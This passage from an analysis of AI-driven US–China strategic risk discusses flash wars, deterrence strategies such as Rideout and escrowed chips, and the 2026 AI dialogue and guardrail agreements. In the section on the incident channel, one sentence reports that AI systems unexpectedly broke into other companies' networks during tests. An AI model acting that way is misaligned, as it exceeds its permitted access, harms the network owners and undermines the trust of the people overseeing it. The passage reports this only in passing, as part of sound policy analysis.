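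A flash war requires fast weapons and fast decisions, and could happen even if AI research had stopped, whereas the other kind of war Brundage describes requires fast research. He notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and thinking about deterrence, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Leaders who believe a point of no return is close may attack on incomplete information.

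Mueller is less worried because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident and that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. If AI makes events harder to predict, that could make leaders more cautious. But this evidence comes from wars that people decided to fight, so it is weaker evidence about a flash war, in which fighting could begin before anyone decided to fight. Kreps thinks a long wait is the greater danger. Brundage's case for preventive war also depends on his forecast that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Slower progress would give governments time to build the arrangements he says are missing.

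A near-crisis in the spring of 2026 is relevant to the shortage of time, though it was unrelated to a race to AGI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and immediately caused alarm, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The military quickly planned to intercept the ship by force. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the operation.

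Biddle's title overstates the danger, because boarding a ship need not have led to war. The episode does show how an error can pass from one analyst to an armed operation even with people involved at every stage. Having time to check helped. If officials have a 20% chance of finding such an error on any given day, they have an 89% chance of finding it within ten days but only a 36% chance within two.

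### Denial and the Rideout strategy

Mueller identifies three strategies for averting an attack on AI development. Denial makes an attack unlikely to work, punishment makes its consequences too severe, and reassurance makes leaving the rival alone more attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on denial, while Patell and Guest (2026) examine how a state could reassure rivals by demonstrating restraint. The table lists the effects of each measure, inferred from how it works.

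| Measure | Crisis stability | Arms race stability |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing and hardening sites | Better, because surprise achieves less | Little change, unless spare capacity looks like a build-up |
| Hiding sites | Better while they stay hidden | Worse, because the rival can't count them |
| Disabling the rival's weapons early | Worse | Worse |
| Threatening retaliation | Better against large, traceable attacks | Worse if the same forces could attack first |
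| AGI Rideout | Better, because leaders can afford to wait | Better if coming second becomes bearable |
| Sharing technology | Better if the benefits depend on peace | Mixed, because sharing also strengthens the rival |
| Leaving sites open to attack | Better only if nobody gains by surprise | Better if the rival feels less need to catch up |
| Demonstrating restraint | Better if rivals believe it | Better if rivals fear falling behind less |

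Dispersal increases the number of sites an attacker must disable, and hardening increases the effort each one takes. Neither gives the rival much to fear, because they can't be used to attack. Their weakest assumption is that the defender can protect everything that matters. Forty data centres are not much safer than four if they all depend on the same power supply or the same few engineers. Mueller warns that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, and that some attacks, such as cyberattacks, may be cheap enough to try even when they will probably fail. Companies would also have to pay for protection in advance, and they may refuse if it slows them down.

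Mueller's version of denial includes destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Such strikes protect one side by doing what both sides fear, and he acknowledges that they could set off a major war. They are better treated separately from building walls and spare capacity.

The Rideout strategy draws on an idea from nuclear strategy. A government whose missiles can survive a first strike can "ride out" an attack before deciding what to do, so it doesn't have to fire on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They do not try to win the race or slow it down. If the strategy worked, falling behind for a while would be less frightening, and the race would be less urgent. In the payoff table for building faster, the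 loss from coming second would shrink from 5 towards the cost of speeding up.

Stability depends on whether countermeasures can keep up with new weapons. A country can adapt in time if a rival's new weapon takes a year to deploy and the countermeasure takes six months, but it may not be able to if an intelligence explosion produces a new kind of cyberattack every week. Countermeasures could also alarm the rival, because a system that finds and disables hostile AI might be just as good at starting an attack.

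### Punishment

Threatening retaliation costs less than protecting every site, and both countries already have large armed forces and nuclear weapons, which Mueller thinks probably discourage any large attack on AI infrastructure. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over one damaged data centre, and a secret saboteur may expect to go unidentified.

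Suppose B would gain 5 from an act of sabotage and lose 40 if A retaliated. If B thinks A has only a 10% chance of tracing the attack, its expected loss is 4, so it goes ahead. At 50%, the expected loss is 20, so it holds back. Mueller considers better ways of tracing attacks clearly desirable, and they threaten only those planning an attack. But tracing an attack takes time, and a fast takeoff might be over before investigators could identify the attacker.

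The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race from attacking the leader's AI programme. That state might gladly see both programmes destroyed, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. The leader would then have to threaten more than its rival's data centres. The larger the threat, the more the rival may doubt it, and the forces that make it believable could also be used for a first strike.

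### Reassurance and demonstrated restraint

Reassurance tries to make peace more attractive to the rival. A could share technology, open its programme to inspection or deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller notes that A can't maximise both protection and vulnerability, so leaving infrastructure vulnerable conflicts with denial. Exposed sites could also give B a reason to move first in a crisis. The approach's weakest premise is that B will believe A's gestures are sincere. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government can nearly always find support for its suspicions. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

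Patell and Guest study a harder case, in which A may soon be strong enough to crush B and wants B to believe that it won't. Gestures of goodwill prove little, because an aggressive government that valued dominating B at 100 would still give up 30 to keep B from attacking in the meantime. A payment that A loses only if it breaks its word works better, but it has to be worth more than 100.

One way to arrange this is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that A forfeits if it attacks. Patell and Guest suggest that A keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if A broke its promise. The deposit might deter A less as A grows. If A deposited wealth worth 5% of its annual output and its economy then grew 30% a year, the deposit would be worth less than 0.4% of annual output after ten years. A might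 also take the chips back by force if it became very strong.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Even imperfect shields would directly improve crisis stability if they made defence likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail. But B would have to verify that A's weapons had this limit, that A had no secret weapons without it, and that A's AI would not design a replacement. The technology doesn't exist yet, and Patell and Guest call such mechanisms speculative.

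Their more practical proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and giving Congress more control over decisions to use force. Each would be weak alone, but B may not need much reassurance if it already doubts that A could or would dominate it. Some of these steps could speed up the race. For example, if the US government announced special oversight of weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

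None of this addresses the suspicion that an ordinary AI build-up is secretly military. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware. A rival could then watch civilian AI grow without assuming it was military. They admit that the two are now almost impossible to tell apart. A state that wanted to cheat could also leave out the distinguishing features.

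### The American and Chinese steps of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

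The incident channel and the memorandum could both serve crisis stability. Biddle mentions cases in which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during tests. If this happened to a Chinese data centre, Beijing might take it for the start of a sabotage campaign, and Washington could use the channel to explain. Beijing would want evidence, since a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. A message would also be too slow to stop a flash war once it had begun. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Still, Brundage notes that nuclear hotlines came only after the Cuban missile crisis, and this time the two governments have agreed on a channel before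 a comparable scare.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

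Human involvement would make a flash war less likely if it slowed decisions down. The false report about the Chinese ship suggests that having humans involved isn't enough by itself, because people in a hurry can act on a machine's mistake. A more useful rule might set a minimum time for checking AI-produced warnings before anyone uses force, though neither government would want to be bound by such a rule if it expected an attack within minutes.

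The dialogue and the guardrails could improve arms race stability too, if they led to limits on development or to shared measurements that both sides trusted. So far the dialogue is only for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the announced steps don't restrict how fast either country may build. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave China another reason to speed up its own chip production.
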